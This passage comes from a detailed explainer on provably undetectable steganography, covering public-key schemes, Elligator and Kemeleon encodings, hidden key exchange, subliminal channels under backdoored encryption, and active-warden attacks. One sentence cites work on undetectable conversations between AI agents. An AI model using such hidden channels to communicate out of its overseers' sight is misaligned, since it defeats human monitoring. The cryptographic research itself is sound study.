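Squaring the sum gives terms p_i² and cross terms p_i·p_j·s_i·s_j. Each cross term averages to zero over the seeds, because the two labels agree for half of them and differ for the other half. So

average of δ² = ¼·Σ p_i² ≤ ¼·2^−h

The sum of the p_i² is the probability that two draws coincide, which is at most 2^−h, so the average bias is at most ½·2^(−h/2). This is a simple case of the leftover hash lemma, which von Ahn and Hopper rely on. Randomness extractors are functions that use a short random seed to turn an uneven source into nearly uniform bits, and universal hashing is one of the simplest.

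An average bias of 2^−41 requires 80 bits of min-entropy. If a single document has less, Alice can treat a group of documents as one. With the postcards that show a beach nine times in ten, she needs 527 cards for each bit, or about 202,000 cards for a 384-bit ciphertext. Hiding four bits per group with the same bias takes 84 bits of min-entropy, so she sends 96 groups of 553 cards, about 53,000 in all. But she needs 16 draws per group instead of two, which raises the number of cards she samples from about 405,000 to about 849,000.

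With a shared key, STF needed only 132 cards for four bits, because the warden sees only the average over all secret labellings. A public labelling f has to be even by itself, because the warden knows it. On a channel with 20 bits of min-entropy and one hidden bit per document, the typical bias is about 0.0005. A warden who counts labels then has an advantage of about 0.12 after 100,000 documents, a weakness that STF does not have.

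Another difficulty is that the calculation above assumes the history is independent of the seed, but in the game the warden chooses the history after seeing the seed. Suppose that Alice usually grants requests, and the warden's history ends by asking her for a photograph with the label 0. If nine in ten of her normal replies then have that label, but only about half do when she is hiding ciphertext bits, a single document gives the warden an advantage of about 0.4. The theorem avoids such cases by assuming that f is nearly unbiased after every history. The hashing argument of von Ahn and Hopper establishes this only for histories chosen independently of the seed.

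### Why ordinary ciphertexts stand out

The usual definition of secure encryption requires only that nobody can tell the ciphertexts of two messages apart. An encryption scheme could begin every ciphertext with the same header and still meet this definition. Public-key steganography needs pseudorandom ciphertexts, which the common public-key systems do not produce by default.

RSA, for instance, produces numbers below a public modulus N, which programs store as strings of k bits. If N is three quarters of 2^k, a quarter of all k-bit strings are too large to be RSA values. Twenty random strings would all fall below N only 0.3 per cent of the time. A warden who extracts 20 values from Alice's documents and finds none above N can therefore be almost sure that they are not random.

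ElGamal encryption sends powers of a public number g modulo a prime P. Designers usually choose g so that its powers form a small subgroup whose size is a prime Q. Anyone can test a value y by computing y^Q modulo P, which is 1 exactly when y belongs to the subgroup. If P = 2Q + 1, every ElGamal value passes this test, but only half of the nonzero remainders do.

### Trapdoor permutations

A trapdoor permutation π rearranges the set of all k-bit strings. Anyone can compute π(x), but going back from π(x) to x requires a secret, the trapdoor. If Bob publishes π and keeps the trapdoor, Alice can encrypt a hiddentext of n bits like this:

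1. She picks two random k-bit strings, x₀ and r.
2. For i = 1, 2, …, n, she computes a bit b_i from x_{i−1} and r, using the same parity rule as the hash function above, and then sets x_i = π(x_{i−1}).
3. She combines the bits b₁, …, b_n with the hiddentext by flipping each hiddentext bit for which b_i is 1.
4. The ciphertext consists of x_n, r and the flipped hiddentext.

Bob uses the trapdoor to recover x₀ from x_n, recomputes the bits and undoes the flips. The string x_n is exactly uniform because π only rearranges the strings, and r is chosen uniformly. The bits b_i look random to anyone who cannot invert π.

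RSA does not quite meet this requirement, because it rearranges the numbers below N rather than all k-bit strings. Von Ahn and Hopper correct this with a method by the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung. For example, suppose ciphertext values run from 0 to 5 but should fill the three-bit range from 0 to 7. Alice tosses a coin for each value and keeps the value if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she replaces a value of 0 or 1 with 7 minus that value, which gives 7 or 6, and starts again for any other value. Each of the eight results has probability 1/12 per attempt, so the final value is uniform. Bob recognises 6 and 7 as replacements and reverses them. With real moduli, Alice needs at most two attempts on average.

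In the paper's ElGamal version, the powers of g give every nonzero remainder, so the subgroup test no longer works. Alice picks random exponents until the power of g is at most 2^(k−1), which again takes at most two attempts on average, and sends that power as a string of k − 1 bits. Only the value from which she and Bob derive the encryption key lies in the subgroup, and she never sends it.

### Elliptic curves

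Elliptic-curve systems offer similar security with much shorter ciphertexts. A curve consists of the pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a prime, where b is a constant. Alice begins a ciphertext with a random point on the curve, and programs usually encode that point as little more than its x-coordinate.

Bernstein, Hamburg and colleagues (2013), in *Elligator*, explain why this coordinate gives the sender away. The warden computes x³ − 3x + b and checks whether it is a square modulo the prime. It always is for a real point, but only about half the time for a random string. Twenty random strings would all pass only about once in a million tries. ImperialViolet (2013) describes the same test for the popular Curve25519, along with an easier one. Curve25519 coordinates have only 255 bits, so the last bit of a 256-bit string is always zero. Alice can set that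 bit at random, but the square test is much harder to defeat.

An earlier solution by Bodo Möller uses two related curves chosen so that every string is an x-coordinate on one or the other. Alice picks a curve at random and sends an x-coordinate from it. This makes the ciphertext uniform, but Bob's public key is twice as long because it needs a point on each curve.

Elligator uses a single curve and matches about half of its points one-to-one with strings that are practically uniform. Alice generates random points until she gets one from that half, which takes about two tries on average, and sends the matching string. Bob converts it back into the point. Earlier maps assigned different numbers of strings to different points, so with them Alice would also have to reject some points to even out the distribution. Elligator 2, the more flexible of the paper's two maps, works on Curve25519 and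 many other curves.

### Lattice-based encryption

A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. ML-KEM, which the US agency NIST standardised in August 2024, is meant to resist such attacks. It is a key-encapsulation mechanism, in which Alice uses Bob's public key to produce a ciphertext and a secret key, and Bob recovers the same key from the ciphertext. Alice can then encrypt the hiddentext with that key.

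ML-KEM ciphertexts do not look random either. Most of a ciphertext in ML-KEM-768, the medium-strength version, consists of 768 numbers between 0 and 3,328, and ML-KEM-768 rounds each to one of 1,024 values. The 3,329 possible numbers don't divide evenly among these values, so 257 of the values each stand for four numbers and the other 767 each stand for three. About 237 of the 768 rounded numbers in a ciphertext belong to the group of 257, compared with about 193 in random data. A warden who counts them can tell a single ciphertext from random data with an advantage of about 0.93.

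Günther, Stebila and Veitch (2026), in *Kemeleon Encodings*, a draft specification from July, remove this pattern in three steps:

1. For each rounded value, Alice picks at random one of the numbers it could have come from.
2. She treats 256 of these numbers as the digits of one large number in base 3,329.
3. She adds a random multiple of 3,329²⁵⁶, which spreads the result almost evenly over all 3,072-bit strings.

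Bob takes the remainder after division by 3,329²⁵⁶, reads off the digits and rounds them again. Each encoded string is within 2^−76 of uniform if the original numbers are uniform. The random choices have to stay secret because a warden who knew them could decode a suspicious string, encode it again and see whether the same string came back.

This encoding never fails, but it lengthens an ML-KEM-768 ciphertext from 1,088 to 1,536 bytes. A variant produces 1,252 bytes but succeeds only 77 per cent of the time, so Alice sometimes has to start again, and the delay might reveal that she is hiding a message. The draft also covers public keys, for cases where the parties have to hide those too. An encoded ML-KEM-768 public key is 1,184 bytes long, the same as an ordinary one.

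Veitch and Rosenburg (2025) note in *Kemeleon* that Elligator's strings are nearly uniform even to an observer with unlimited computing power, whereas Kemeleon's look random only if a lattice problem called module learning with errors is hard. Cautious designers often combine an elliptic-curve scheme with a lattice scheme so that the message stays secret if either remains unbroken. Placing the two ciphertexts side by side can provide this protection for secrecy but not for steganography, because the warden needs to recognise only one of them to detect the message.

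*Hybrid Obfuscated Key Exchange and KEMs* (Günther, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts one ciphertext inside the other. Alice produces an elliptic-curve ciphertext with Elligator and uses its key to encrypt the ML-KEM ciphertext. If an attacker breaks the lattice scheme, the elliptic-curve key still hides the ML-KEM ciphertext. An attacker who breaks the elliptic curve instead can decrypt the inner ciphertext but finds only a Kemeleon string, and the outer ciphertext remains uniform. The paper's security definition gives the attacker the receiver's public key, as public-key steganography requires.

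The table compares ciphertext lengths for a 128-bit hiddentext. The ciphertext is 2,048 bits long for the trapdoor permutation and for RSA, and about 256 bits for an elliptic-curve point. The last column assumes that each document, or each group of documents on less varied channels, carries four hidden bits.

| Encryption | Ciphertext in bits | Documents or groups |
|---|---|---|
| General trapdoor permutation | 4,224 | 1,056 |
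| RSA with Young and Yung's correction | 2,176 | 544 |
| Elliptic curve with Elligator | 384 | 96 |
| ML-KEM-768 with Kemeleon | 12,416 | 3,104 |
| Kemeleon inside Elligator | 12,672 | 3,168 |

Protecting against quantum computers therefore requires about 32 times as many documents. Some other lattice schemes, including Saber and FrodoKEM, produce ciphertexts that look random without any encoding.

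### Who has to publish a key

Alice needs Bob's public key but doesn't need one of her own. Von Ahn and Hopper give the example of a government employee who wants to leak a story to a newspaper reporter. The reporter can print a public key in the paper every day. Everyone then knows that the reporter welcomes hidden messages, but the employee is still protected, because the proof shows that the employee's documents look the same as anyone else's.

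The reporter, however, must try to decode the documents of everyone who might be a source, because nothing marks the employee's as containing a message. A source also has to obtain the reporter's public key without drawing attention, which is easier from a newspaper than from a website that records its visitors. If the hiddentext of the first message includes a fresh 128-bit key, the two can then switch to a shared-key scheme such as STF, which works on much less varied channels.

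The arrangement fails if Bob is also under suspicion, because publishing an encryption key reveals a good deal to the warden. Von Ahn and Hopper think the most likely solution is a public directory of everyone's keys, since an entry would not single anyone out. A warden could still forbid prisoners to publish keys.

An algorithm substitution attack doesn't require anyone to publish a key. Von Ahn and Hopper describe one in which the designer of a steganography program doctors it, building in his own public key. An expert who took the program apart would find the key but could not use it to read what other copies had leaked.

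### Is any public-key encryption enough?

With a shared key, secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions do, relative to the channel oracle. For public keys, von Ahn and Hopper proved only one direction of the equivalence, that a secure public-key stegosystem is also a secure public-key encryption scheme. This holds because a program that can tell the stegotexts of two hiddentexts apart with advantage a can tell at least one of them from covertext with advantage a/2.

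They left open whether public-key steganography is possible whenever a secure public-key encryption scheme exists. A sender and receiver who share a key can use a pseudorandom generator to turn any message into random-looking bits. But a public-key ciphertext must have enough structure for Bob to decrypt it, and nobody had a general way to hide that structure.

The full version by von Ahn and Hopper covers a broad class of schemes, those built from values that anyone can recognise and that make up a reasonable share of all strings. To hide one bit, Alice writes down a long list of random strings, finds the first valid value, and replaces it with her own. Bob looks for the first valid value in the list. If half of all strings are valid, a list of 256 lacks a valid one with probability 2^−256. With 2,048-bit strings, sending a single bit this way takes more than half a million bits, but it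 shows that the method works in principle. Von Ahn and Hopper thought that all publicly known public-key systems met the condition. A scheme whose valid values were extremely rare would not, because a random list would almost never contain one.

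## Can two parties agree on a key without anyone noticing?

Public-key steganography requires Bob to publish a key, which is risky if the warden suspects him as well as Alice. Alice and Bob can instead create a shared key within an ordinary-looking conversation. Von Ahn and Hopper call this steganographic key exchange.

In their definition, Alice uses private random bits to produce l documents for Bob, and Bob uses his own private random bits to produce l documents for Alice. Neither has to wait for the other. Each then combines the documents received with their own private bits to compute a key, and the two keys must agree except with negligible probability. To test security, the warden receives one of two triples and has to determine which:

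- exchange: Alice's documents, Bob's documents and the key they computed
- cover: covertext from Alice, covertext from Bob and an unrelated random key

The exchange is secure if every efficient warden has only a negligible advantage when given the documents and the key together. Testing them separately would not be enough. If Alice and Bob sent only covertext and then applied a public hash function to all of it, the documents would be normal and the key would look random by itself, but the warden could compute the key too.

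The joint test also makes the key safe to use afterwards. If nobody can tell the first triple from the second, Alice and Bob can treat their key as a random one they had always shared. The insecurity of the whole conversation is then at most the insecurity of the key exchange plus that of the shared-key stegosystem they use next.

### Diffie–Hellman key exchange

The Diffie–Hellman protocol lets two people who share no secret create one by exchanging public messages. According to LibreTexts' *Diffie Hellman Key Agreement*, it was the first published instance of public-key cryptography.

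Alice and Bob publicly agree on a prime P and a number g, and keep only the remainder after dividing by P. For example, with P = 23 and g = 5, Alice picks a secret exponent a = 3 and sends 10, the remainder of 5³ = 125. Bob picks a secret exponent b = 9 and sends 11, the remainder of 5⁹. Alice raises Bob's number to her exponent, and Bob raises Alice's number to his. Both get the remainder of g^(ab), which is 20 here.

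The warden sees 10 and 11. With such a small prime, he can find the exponents by trying every possibility, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer if P is a well-chosen 2,048-bit prime.

Even then, g^(ab) does not look random. In the example, the powers of 5 with even exponents are the squares, and anyone can recognise a square because its 11th power is 1. Neither 10 nor 11 is a square, so a and b are odd. Their product ab is therefore odd too, and the key cannot be a square. This relation always holds for a genuine key but only half the time for a random number, so a warden who checks it has an advantage of 0.5.

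The usual remedy is to work in a subgroup whose size is a large prime Q. Write P = rQ + 1, where r is called the cofactor, and let ĝ = g^r. In the example Q is 11, r is 2, ĝ is 25 − 23 = 2, and the powers of ĝ are the 11 squares. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption is that no efficient program A has more than a negligible advantage in telling the real key from a random member of the subgroup:

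Adv_DDH(A) = | Pr[A(ĝ^a, ĝ^b, ĝ^(ab)) = 1] − Pr[A(ĝ^a, ĝ^b, ĝ^c) = 1] |

Here a, b and c are independent random exponents. A program that could find a from ĝ^a would break the DDH assumption, because it could then compute ĝ^(ab). Nobody has shown that breaking DDH would let a program find exponents, so DDH is a stronger assumption than the hardness of finding them.

### Hiding the exchange

Von Ahn and Hopper's protocol uses a public function f that gives each document a nearly unbiased bit, as in their public-key scheme. Alice does the following, and Bob does the same with his exponent b:

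1. She picks random exponents a until the top bit of g^a modulo P is 0.
2. She drops that bit and hides the remaining bits in her documents, one per document, by rejection sampling with f.
3. She applies f to Bob's documents and puts the 0 back in front, which gives her g^b.
4. She raises g^b to the power ra, which gives the key ĝ^(ab).

In the example, numbers have five bits. Alice's 10 is 01010, so she hides 1010 in four documents. If Bob first picks the exponent 5, he gets 20, or 10100, and has to try again. With b = 9 he gets 11, or 01011, and hides 1011. The key is 20² modulo 23, which is 9.

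Step 1 makes the hidden bits look random, as in von Ahn and Hopper's version of ElGamal, and takes at most two attempts on average. In the example, every four-bit string is then equally likely except 0000, which never occurs. For a 2,048-bit prime, random bits would produce the missing string with probability 2^−2047.

Alice sends a power of g rather than a power of ĝ because anyone can recognise members of the subgroup. But the key has to lie in the subgroup, where the DDH assumption applies. Multiplying the exponent by r in step 4 puts the key there without changing what she sends.

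### Why the bound contains a factor of four

The proof turns a warden W into a program A that attacks DDH. A receives three members of the subgroup, X = ĝ^a, Y = ĝ^b and Z, and has to decide whether Z is ĝ^(ab) or random. Alice's real messages come from the whole group, so A first has to find a number u that she might have sent, which means that u^r = X. It computes

u = X^s · g^(nQ)

where s is chosen so that rs leaves the remainder 1 when divided by Q, and n is a random number from 0 to r − 1. Raising u to the power r turns the first factor into X and the second into 1. When r is 2, u is simply a random square root of X. In the example, X is 8 and its square roots are 10 and 13, and Alice sent 10.

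A finds a number v for Bob in the same way. If u and v both begin with 0, A hides them in documents, gives W the documents and Z, and outputs whatever W outputs. Otherwise, A outputs 0. W receives a genuine exchange if Z is the real key, and documents that hide random bits, with an unrelated key, if Z is random. Those documents differ from covertext only because of the bias of f.

Each number begins with 0 at least half the time, so A can use W at least a quarter of the time. In the worst case its advantage is therefore only a quarter of W's, apart from the effect of the bias. With |P| for the number of bits in P and δ for the bias of f, von Ahn and Hopper's bound is

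insecurity of the exchange (time t) ≤ 4·insecurity of DDH (time t + T) + 4·|P|·δ

where T is the time needed to hide the two numbers. The second 4 is generous, since replacing the documents one at a time gives a factor of 2. If the DDH insecurity is 2^−80, the first term is 2^−78. With a 2,048-bit prime and δ = 2^−41, the second is 2^−28, or about 4·10⁻⁹. The bias of f therefore matters far more here than the factor of four in front of the DDH term.

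### What an exchange costs

With a 2,048-bit prime, each party hides 2,047 bits. At one bit per document, this takes 2,047 documents and an average of about 4,094 draws. Elliptic curves allow the same kind of exchange with much shorter messages. A key share on Curve25519 is 32 bytes (Albrecht, 2025), and Elligator can make it look like random bits. The table lists the documents and draws each party needs.

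| Exchange | Documents at 1 bit each | Average draws | Documents at 4 bits each | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048-bit prime | 2,047 | 4,094 | 512 | 8,192 |
| 256-bit curve | 256 | 512 | 64 | 1,024 |

If Alice takes a photograph every ten seconds and hides one bit in each photograph she sends, she needs more than 11 hours with the prime and 85 minutes with the curve. If the messages are instead postcards, each with a nine in ten chance of showing a beach, hiding one bit with a bias of about 2^−41 takes 527 cards. Each party would then send more than a million cards with the prime or about 135,000 with the curve.

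The lattice-based scheme ML-KEM also allows an exchange, but Bob can't send his half until he has received Alice's. She hides a fresh public key, and he hides a ciphertext made with it. By Albrecht's figures for the medium-strength version, the key and the ciphertext are each more than 30 times as long as a curve message, even before the encoding that makes them look random.

### Knowing when to start

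Alice can't announce that she wants to exchange a key. Von Ahn and Hopper say the parties need a one-bit "secret channel" to alert Bob to the attempt. Alice and Bob also need to agree on the prime, the function f and the document at which the exchange begins. Two people using the same program could take all of this from its published instructions, but each would still have to suspect that the other was using it.

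Alice and Bob can each assume that a key exchange is under way and check afterwards whether it was. Let K be the key and F a pseudorandom function. Alice hides F_K(A, H_A) in her next documents and Bob hides F_K(B, H_B) in his, where A and B are their names and H_A and H_B are the histories of their messages. Each then computes the value that the other should have sent and compares it with the one received.

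If Bob never took part, Alice decodes a meaningless number from his ordinary documents and computes a key that nobody else has. With 128-bit values, his next documents would match what she expects with a probability of about 2^−128. The failed attempt wastes her time but doesn't reveal that she tried, because her documents look normal either way. She could therefore attempt an exchange with everyone she writes to.

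The protocol has two flows, one in each direction, whereas many authenticated key exchanges need three. Two are enough because von Ahn and Hopper assume that the warden only watches. They argue that this assumption is more plausible here than in ordinary key exchange, because an attacker can't tell that there is an exchange to interfere with.

### When the warden chooses the channel last

The proof also assumes that f is nearly unbiased on the channel, but if f is published in advance, a warden who can influence the channel may choose one on which f is biased. Horel, Park and colleagues (2018), in *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption*, study an extreme case in which a government allows people to communicate only through an encryption scheme of its own design, holds all the decryption keys, and arrests anyone whose decrypted messages look suspicious. Alice and Bob have never met, and the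 government may know their protocol before it designs the scheme.

The only restriction is that the encryption must be semantically secure, meaning that nobody without the decryption key can efficiently tell the encryptions of two messages apart. A government might accept this restriction because it wants to stop foreign powers from reading the messages.

Horel and colleagues define a subliminal communication scheme as a protocol in which Alice and Bob take turns sending ciphertexts and Bob ends up with Alice's hiddentext. The visible messages inside the ciphertexts can follow any distribution, even one that repeats the same sentence forever. An efficient observer who has both decryption keys must be unable to tell the conversation from an innocent one. This must hold for every semantically secure encryption scheme, every distribution of visible messages and every hiddentext.

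This rules out the simplest approach, in which Bob applies one fixed function f to each ciphertext. The government can take any secure encryption scheme and make the program encrypt again whenever f gives 0, up to 20 times in all. If f originally gave 1 at least half the time for some message, it now gives 0 less than once in a million times. If f gives 0 more often, the government can favour 0 instead. The modified scheme is still semantically secure, because an outsider could do the same repeated encryption without the decryption key. Here the government uses rejection sampling against Alice, who can no longer send both bits unnoticed.

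A second impossibility result covers channels in general. It uses channels in which each successive bit has between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of being 1, whatever came before. Documents from such a channel can have arbitrarily high min-entropy if they are long enough. Yet for any fixed yes-or-no question about a conversation, there is a channel of this kind on which the answer is the same at least 90 per cent of the time. One such question is whether Bob would decode the conversation as the hiddentext m₁. If Alice tosses a coin to choose between m₁ and m₂, Bob must decode m₁ about half the time, so a warden who runs Bob's decoder can detect her with an advantage of about 0.4.

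Horel and colleagues present this result as also covering steganographic key exchange. But in their formal definition, Bob decodes using only the documents exchanged. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover a receiver who also uses a private exponent, because the warden couldn't run that receiver's decoder.

### Drawing the function from the conversation

Horel and colleagues get around the first result by using the conversation to choose the function after the government has committed to an encryption scheme. Alice and Bob first encrypt their visible messages honestly. They then take two consecutive ciphertexts from the same sender, read them as numbers x and y, and write down 1 if x ≥ y and 0 otherwise.

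If x and y are independent draws from the same distribution, x ≥ y is exactly as likely as y ≥ x. The two probabilities add up to 1 plus the probability of a tie, so

Pr[x ≥ y] = ½ + ½·Pr[x = y] ≤ ½ + ½·2^−h

where h is the min-entropy of a ciphertext. Ties are rare in any semantically secure scheme. If they weren't, an outsider could guess a message, encrypt it and see whether the same ciphertext came out.

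The two visible messages usually differ, and the government may even have chosen them. But the comparison doesn't use the decryption key. If its result were noticeably biased for encryptions of two different messages, an outsider could use that bias to distinguish them from two encryptions of the same message, which would break the scheme. The government needs the encryption to be secure, so Alice and Bob can rely on the result having no noticeable bias.

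The trick fails on some channels that have enough min-entropy. For example, if each document began with the time it was sent, the second document in each pair would always be larger, so every comparison would give 0.

Repeating the comparison produces a string of nearly random bits that the government can read too. Alice and Bob use this string as the seed of a hash function, and then proceed as before:

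1. They exchange Diffie–Hellman messages by encrypting each visible message repeatedly until the hash of the ciphertext gives the bits they want.
2. They use the resulting key to encrypt the hiddentext into random-looking bits.
3. They hide those bits in later ciphertexts with the same hash function.

The main theorem is that this construction is a subliminal communication scheme if there is a key exchange whose messages and key together look random. Diffie–Hellman qualifies under the DDH assumption. The proof replaces the seed, the exchange messages and the encrypted hiddentext with truly random strings, one at a time. As in von Ahn and Hopper's definition, the key must look random alongside the exchange messages because Alice's later ciphertexts depend on it.

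Establishing the seed takes slightly more than log k rounds, with one ciphertext sent in each direction per round. After that, a ciphertext can carry c·log₂(k) bits for any constant c, which takes about k^c encryptions. With k = 128 and c = 1, each ciphertext carries seven bits and takes about 128 encryptions, so a 256-bit exchange message needs 37 ciphertexts and about 4,700 encryptions. A scheme that must work with every semantically secure encryption scheme cannot carry more than order log k bits per ciphertext, because semantic security guarantees only slightly more min-entropy than that.

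Two rounds are enough for the seed if ciphertexts are less than twice as long as the messages inside them, because Alice and Bob can then extract several bits from each pair. Two rounds are also enough if the visible messages are varied enough to have min-entropy of more than half their length, in which case a message and its own ciphertext can serve as the pair.

The government could choose keys that are just long enough to stop foreign powers but too short to stop its own larger computers from detecting a bias. Horel and colleagues suggest combining several comparisons into one bit, which is 1 if an odd number of them gave 1. Three comparisons with a bias of 0.1 each give a combined bias of 0.004. They leave open the harder problem of what to do if the government also dictates the random numbers that people use for encryption. Alice would then have no freedom to encrypt again.

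### Exchanging a key through noise

A single wrong bit in a Diffie–Hellman message gives Alice and Bob different keys. In *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, Craver, Li and Yu found that this sensitivity to errors makes key exchange generally impossible if the warden can add even modest noise.

Craver and colleagues worked with a video-chat program that draws animated backgrounds, such as falling rain. Random numbers determine where the raindrops appear, so Alice can replace those numbers with hidden bits, and the receiver can recover them from the picture. They call this a coin-flip channel. It carries hundreds of bits per second, and Alice can send anything that looks like fair coin tosses. But an ordinary error-correcting code would expose her, because the warden could see that the bits formed valid codewords.

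Alice can try to avoid this by assigning many strings to each message and choosing among them at random. Suppose she sends one bit as the majority of three coin tosses. To send a 0, she has to choose evenly among 000, 001, 010 and 100. The warden can turn three of these four strings into a 1 by flipping a single bit. The number of flips needed grows slowly with the length of the string. If Alice uses 10,001 bits to send one bit, the warden has to flip only about 40 of them on average, or 0.4 per cent.

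The reason is that a randomly chosen string that decodes to a given message is usually close to one that decodes to something else, just as almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Craver and colleagues calculate that, at practical lengths, most transmissions have one or two bits that would change the message if altered. Keeping the warden from knowing which bits these are doesn't help enough, because even randomly placed errors often change the message.

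Their own protocol instead has Alice and Bob send a new Diffie–Hellman message in every block. Lightning flashes in the animation mark where blocks begin. Alice and Bob compute candidate keys from the blocks they receive and exchange short hashes of those keys until one matches. If each block arrives intact with probability p and they combine only the latest two, they need 1/p² rounds on average, or four when p is ½. Craver and colleagues calculate an average of 1.73 rounds if each side also tries its two previous blocks, but they treat overlapping attempts as independent. Even if Alice and Bob keep every block, they wait 2.7 rounds on average for one intact block in each direction.

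Shorter messages are more likely to survive random noise. If one bit in a thousand flips, a 4,096-bit block arrives intact 1.7 per cent of the time, and two parties who combine only their latest blocks need about 3,600 rounds on average to agree on a key. A 256-bit curve message arrives intact 77 per cent of the time, which reduces the average to fewer than two rounds. But a warden who can choose which bits to flip can block either exchange indefinitely by flipping one bit in each message, which is 0.02 per cent of a 4,096-bit block or 0.4 per cent of a 256-bit message.

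The impossibility argument applies only if Alice's bits are truly uniform. Craver and colleagues left open whether bits that merely look random to efficient observers could do better. Pseudorandom error-correcting codes achieve this for parties who already share a key. Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2024), in *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, show that public-key versions exist under two specialised hardness assumptions. Such codes would let Alice send a key through noise to a receiver whose public key she already has, but two strangers would first have to get that public key through the noise. Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir address key exchange through noise in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, listed in the *Accepted Papers* (2026) of FOCS, a theoretical computer science conference.

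## What if the warden can alter messages or question the receiver?

Most of the proofs so far assume a warden who only watches. A warden who can also write to the channel might send Bob documents and watch his reactions to find out whether Alice is hiding messages. Or he might alter her documents to destroy any hidden message, even if he can't tell whether one is there. Hopper and colleagues mention postal censors in the Second World War who sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random. Defending against both threats at once is hard because a hidden message that survives alteration gives the warden a way to test Bob.

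### Testing the receiver with a swapped document

Von Ahn and Hopper describe a simple attack on public-key schemes in which a public function f gives each document a bit and Alice's documents spell out a ciphertext:

1. The warden intercepts Alice's documents s₁, s₂, …, s_l.
2. He draws from the channel until he finds a different document with the same bit as s₁, which takes about two draws.
3. He sends Bob the new document followed by s₂, …, s_l.
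4. He watches whether Bob reacts as if he had received a hidden message.

Bob reads the same bits as before, so he recovers the same hiddentext. If Alice sent only covertext, Bob decodes nonsense. If the warden chose a 128-bit hiddentext, the nonsense matches it with a probability of about 2^−128, so the warden's advantage is almost 1 without breaking the encryption.

The attack is realistic. In *On Steganographic Chosen Covertext Security* (2005), Hopper imagines that a message from Alice prompts Bob to do something unusual. If the warden then sends Bob a different, harmless-looking message and Bob does the same thing again, the warden has good reason to suspect Alice. Nothing can stop the warden from resending exactly the same documents, so the definitions of security leave that case out.

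### Which questions may the warden ask?

In a **chosen exactly-one attack**, which von Ahn and Hopper defined, the warden may ask Alice to encode hiddentexts and Bob to decode documents, but never both with the same history. This models a warden who can inject messages into a network but can't replace messages in transit. He has to determine whether Alice and Bob are using steganography with each other, and if they aren't, Bob never reacts.

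The warden can use Bob's public key to hide a message of his own, send it in Alice's name and see whether Bob reacts, so encryption alone is not enough. Alice therefore signs the hiddentext together with the history, encrypts the hiddentext and the signature, and hides the ciphertext by rejection sampling. Bob ignores anything without a valid signature. The warden would have to forge a signature to provoke a reaction, so the scheme's insecurity is at most the sum of the signatures' insecurity, the encryption's insecurity, and the bias of f times the number of documents. The swap still works against this scheme, because it changes neither the history nor the signed hiddentext.

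A **chosen-stegotext attack** allows the swap, because the warden may ask Bob to decode anything except a stegotext that Alice has produced for the same history. Von Ahn and Hopper resist this attack by making only one stegotext valid for each combination of hiddentext, history and random string r. They need a channel that a program can sample, so that the same random bits always give the same document. Alice encrypts the hiddentext using r, then uses a public hash function to derive the program's random bits from r, the history and the ciphertext. Bob recovers r, runs Alice's encoder again, and rejects the documents he received unless they match its output exactly. The proof treats the hash functions as random oracles, which are idealised functions that return an independent random string for each new input.

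Both schemes require Bob to know Alice's public key, so a whistle-blower would also have to publish one. Backes and Cachin removed this requirement in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* (2005). In their game only Bob has a key, and he decodes messages from anyone. The warden questions Bob, submits a hiddentext, receives either stegotext or covertext as a challenge, and questions Bob again before guessing which it was.

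Their strongest notion, security against **chosen-covertext attacks**, lets the warden ask Bob about anything in the second round except the exact challenge. They could not achieve it, so they also defined a **replayable** version in which Bob refuses any documents recognisably equivalent to the challenge. Anyone can apply f and see that a swapped document leaves the bits unchanged, so this rule excludes the swap by definition. Ordinary rejection sampling then suffices if the encryption has pseudorandom ciphertexts and resists the corresponding attack. Such encryption exists under the DDH assumption.

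Hopper achieved the stronger notion later that year, without random oracles. Alice picks a short random seed, encrypts it together with the hiddentext, and uses a PRG to stretch the seed into the random bits that the sampling program uses. Bob decrypts the seed, repeats the encoding, and compares the result with the documents he received. If the warden swaps one document, the comparison fails and Bob doesn't react. The ciphertexts must remain pseudorandom even to an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decrypted, and Hopper constructed such an encryption scheme under the DDH assumption.

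Hopper's scheme needs a program that can sample the channel. His examples of suitable channels include computer games and weather forecasts. Photographs of a street are unsuitable, because nobody can make a camera repeat a picture from a seed. Alice and Bob don't have to agree on the program beforehand, since Alice can include it in the encrypted message.

Chosen-stegotext security is stronger than chosen exactly-one security, and chosen-covertext security is stronger than its replayable version. But the four notions can't all be ranked by strength. Only the two with a known sender also protect against forgeries in Alice's name.

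### Can one scheme withstand every question on every channel?

Whether a black-box scheme could be secure against chosen-covertext attacks remained open for more than a decade. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2018), in *On the Gold Standard for Security of Universal Steganography*, proved that it can on every memoryless channel, where each document is independent of the others. Their sender draws all the documents in advance and hides the message in their order:

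1. Alice draws N documents, and f labels each of them 0 or 1.
2. She computes a hash of the whole set.
3. She encrypts the hiddentext, this hash and some additional keys into a ciphertext of N/8 bits.
4. She arranges the documents so that the labels of the first N/8 spell out the ciphertext. The additional keys determine everything else about the order.
5. She sends all N documents.

Bob decrypts the ciphertext and checks both the hash and the order. If the warden replaces a document, the hash no longer matches. If he swaps two documents with the same label, the order is wrong.

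The ciphertext can't be uniformly random bits, because the labels come from a fixed collection. If half of 8,000 documents are labelled 0, a random order puts about 500 zeros among the first 1,000 labels, with a standard deviation of 14.8. For independent coin tosses it would be 15.8, and a warden who saw enough messages could notice the difference. Berndt and Liśkiewicz get ciphertexts with the right distribution by applying Hopper's scheme to an artificial channel whose documents are strings of such labels.

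They also proved that no black-box scheme is secure on every channel whose distribution depends only on how many documents Alice has already sent. This result assumes that she must choose each document before she draws the next, so she can't hash or rearrange a whole set of documents before sending the first. It also allows the warden different built-in information for each key length.

| Security notion | What Bob won't decode for the warden | Main assumptions | Channels |
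|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen exactly-one | Anything with a history that Alice has used | Signatures, pseudorandom encryption | Any with enough min-entropy |
| Chosen-stegotext | Alice's exact stegotexts | Trapdoor permutations, random oracles | Any that a program can sample |
| Replayable chosen-covertext | The challenge and recognisable replays | DDH | Any with enough min-entropy |
| Chosen-covertext, by Hopper | The exact challenge | DDH | Any that a program can sample |
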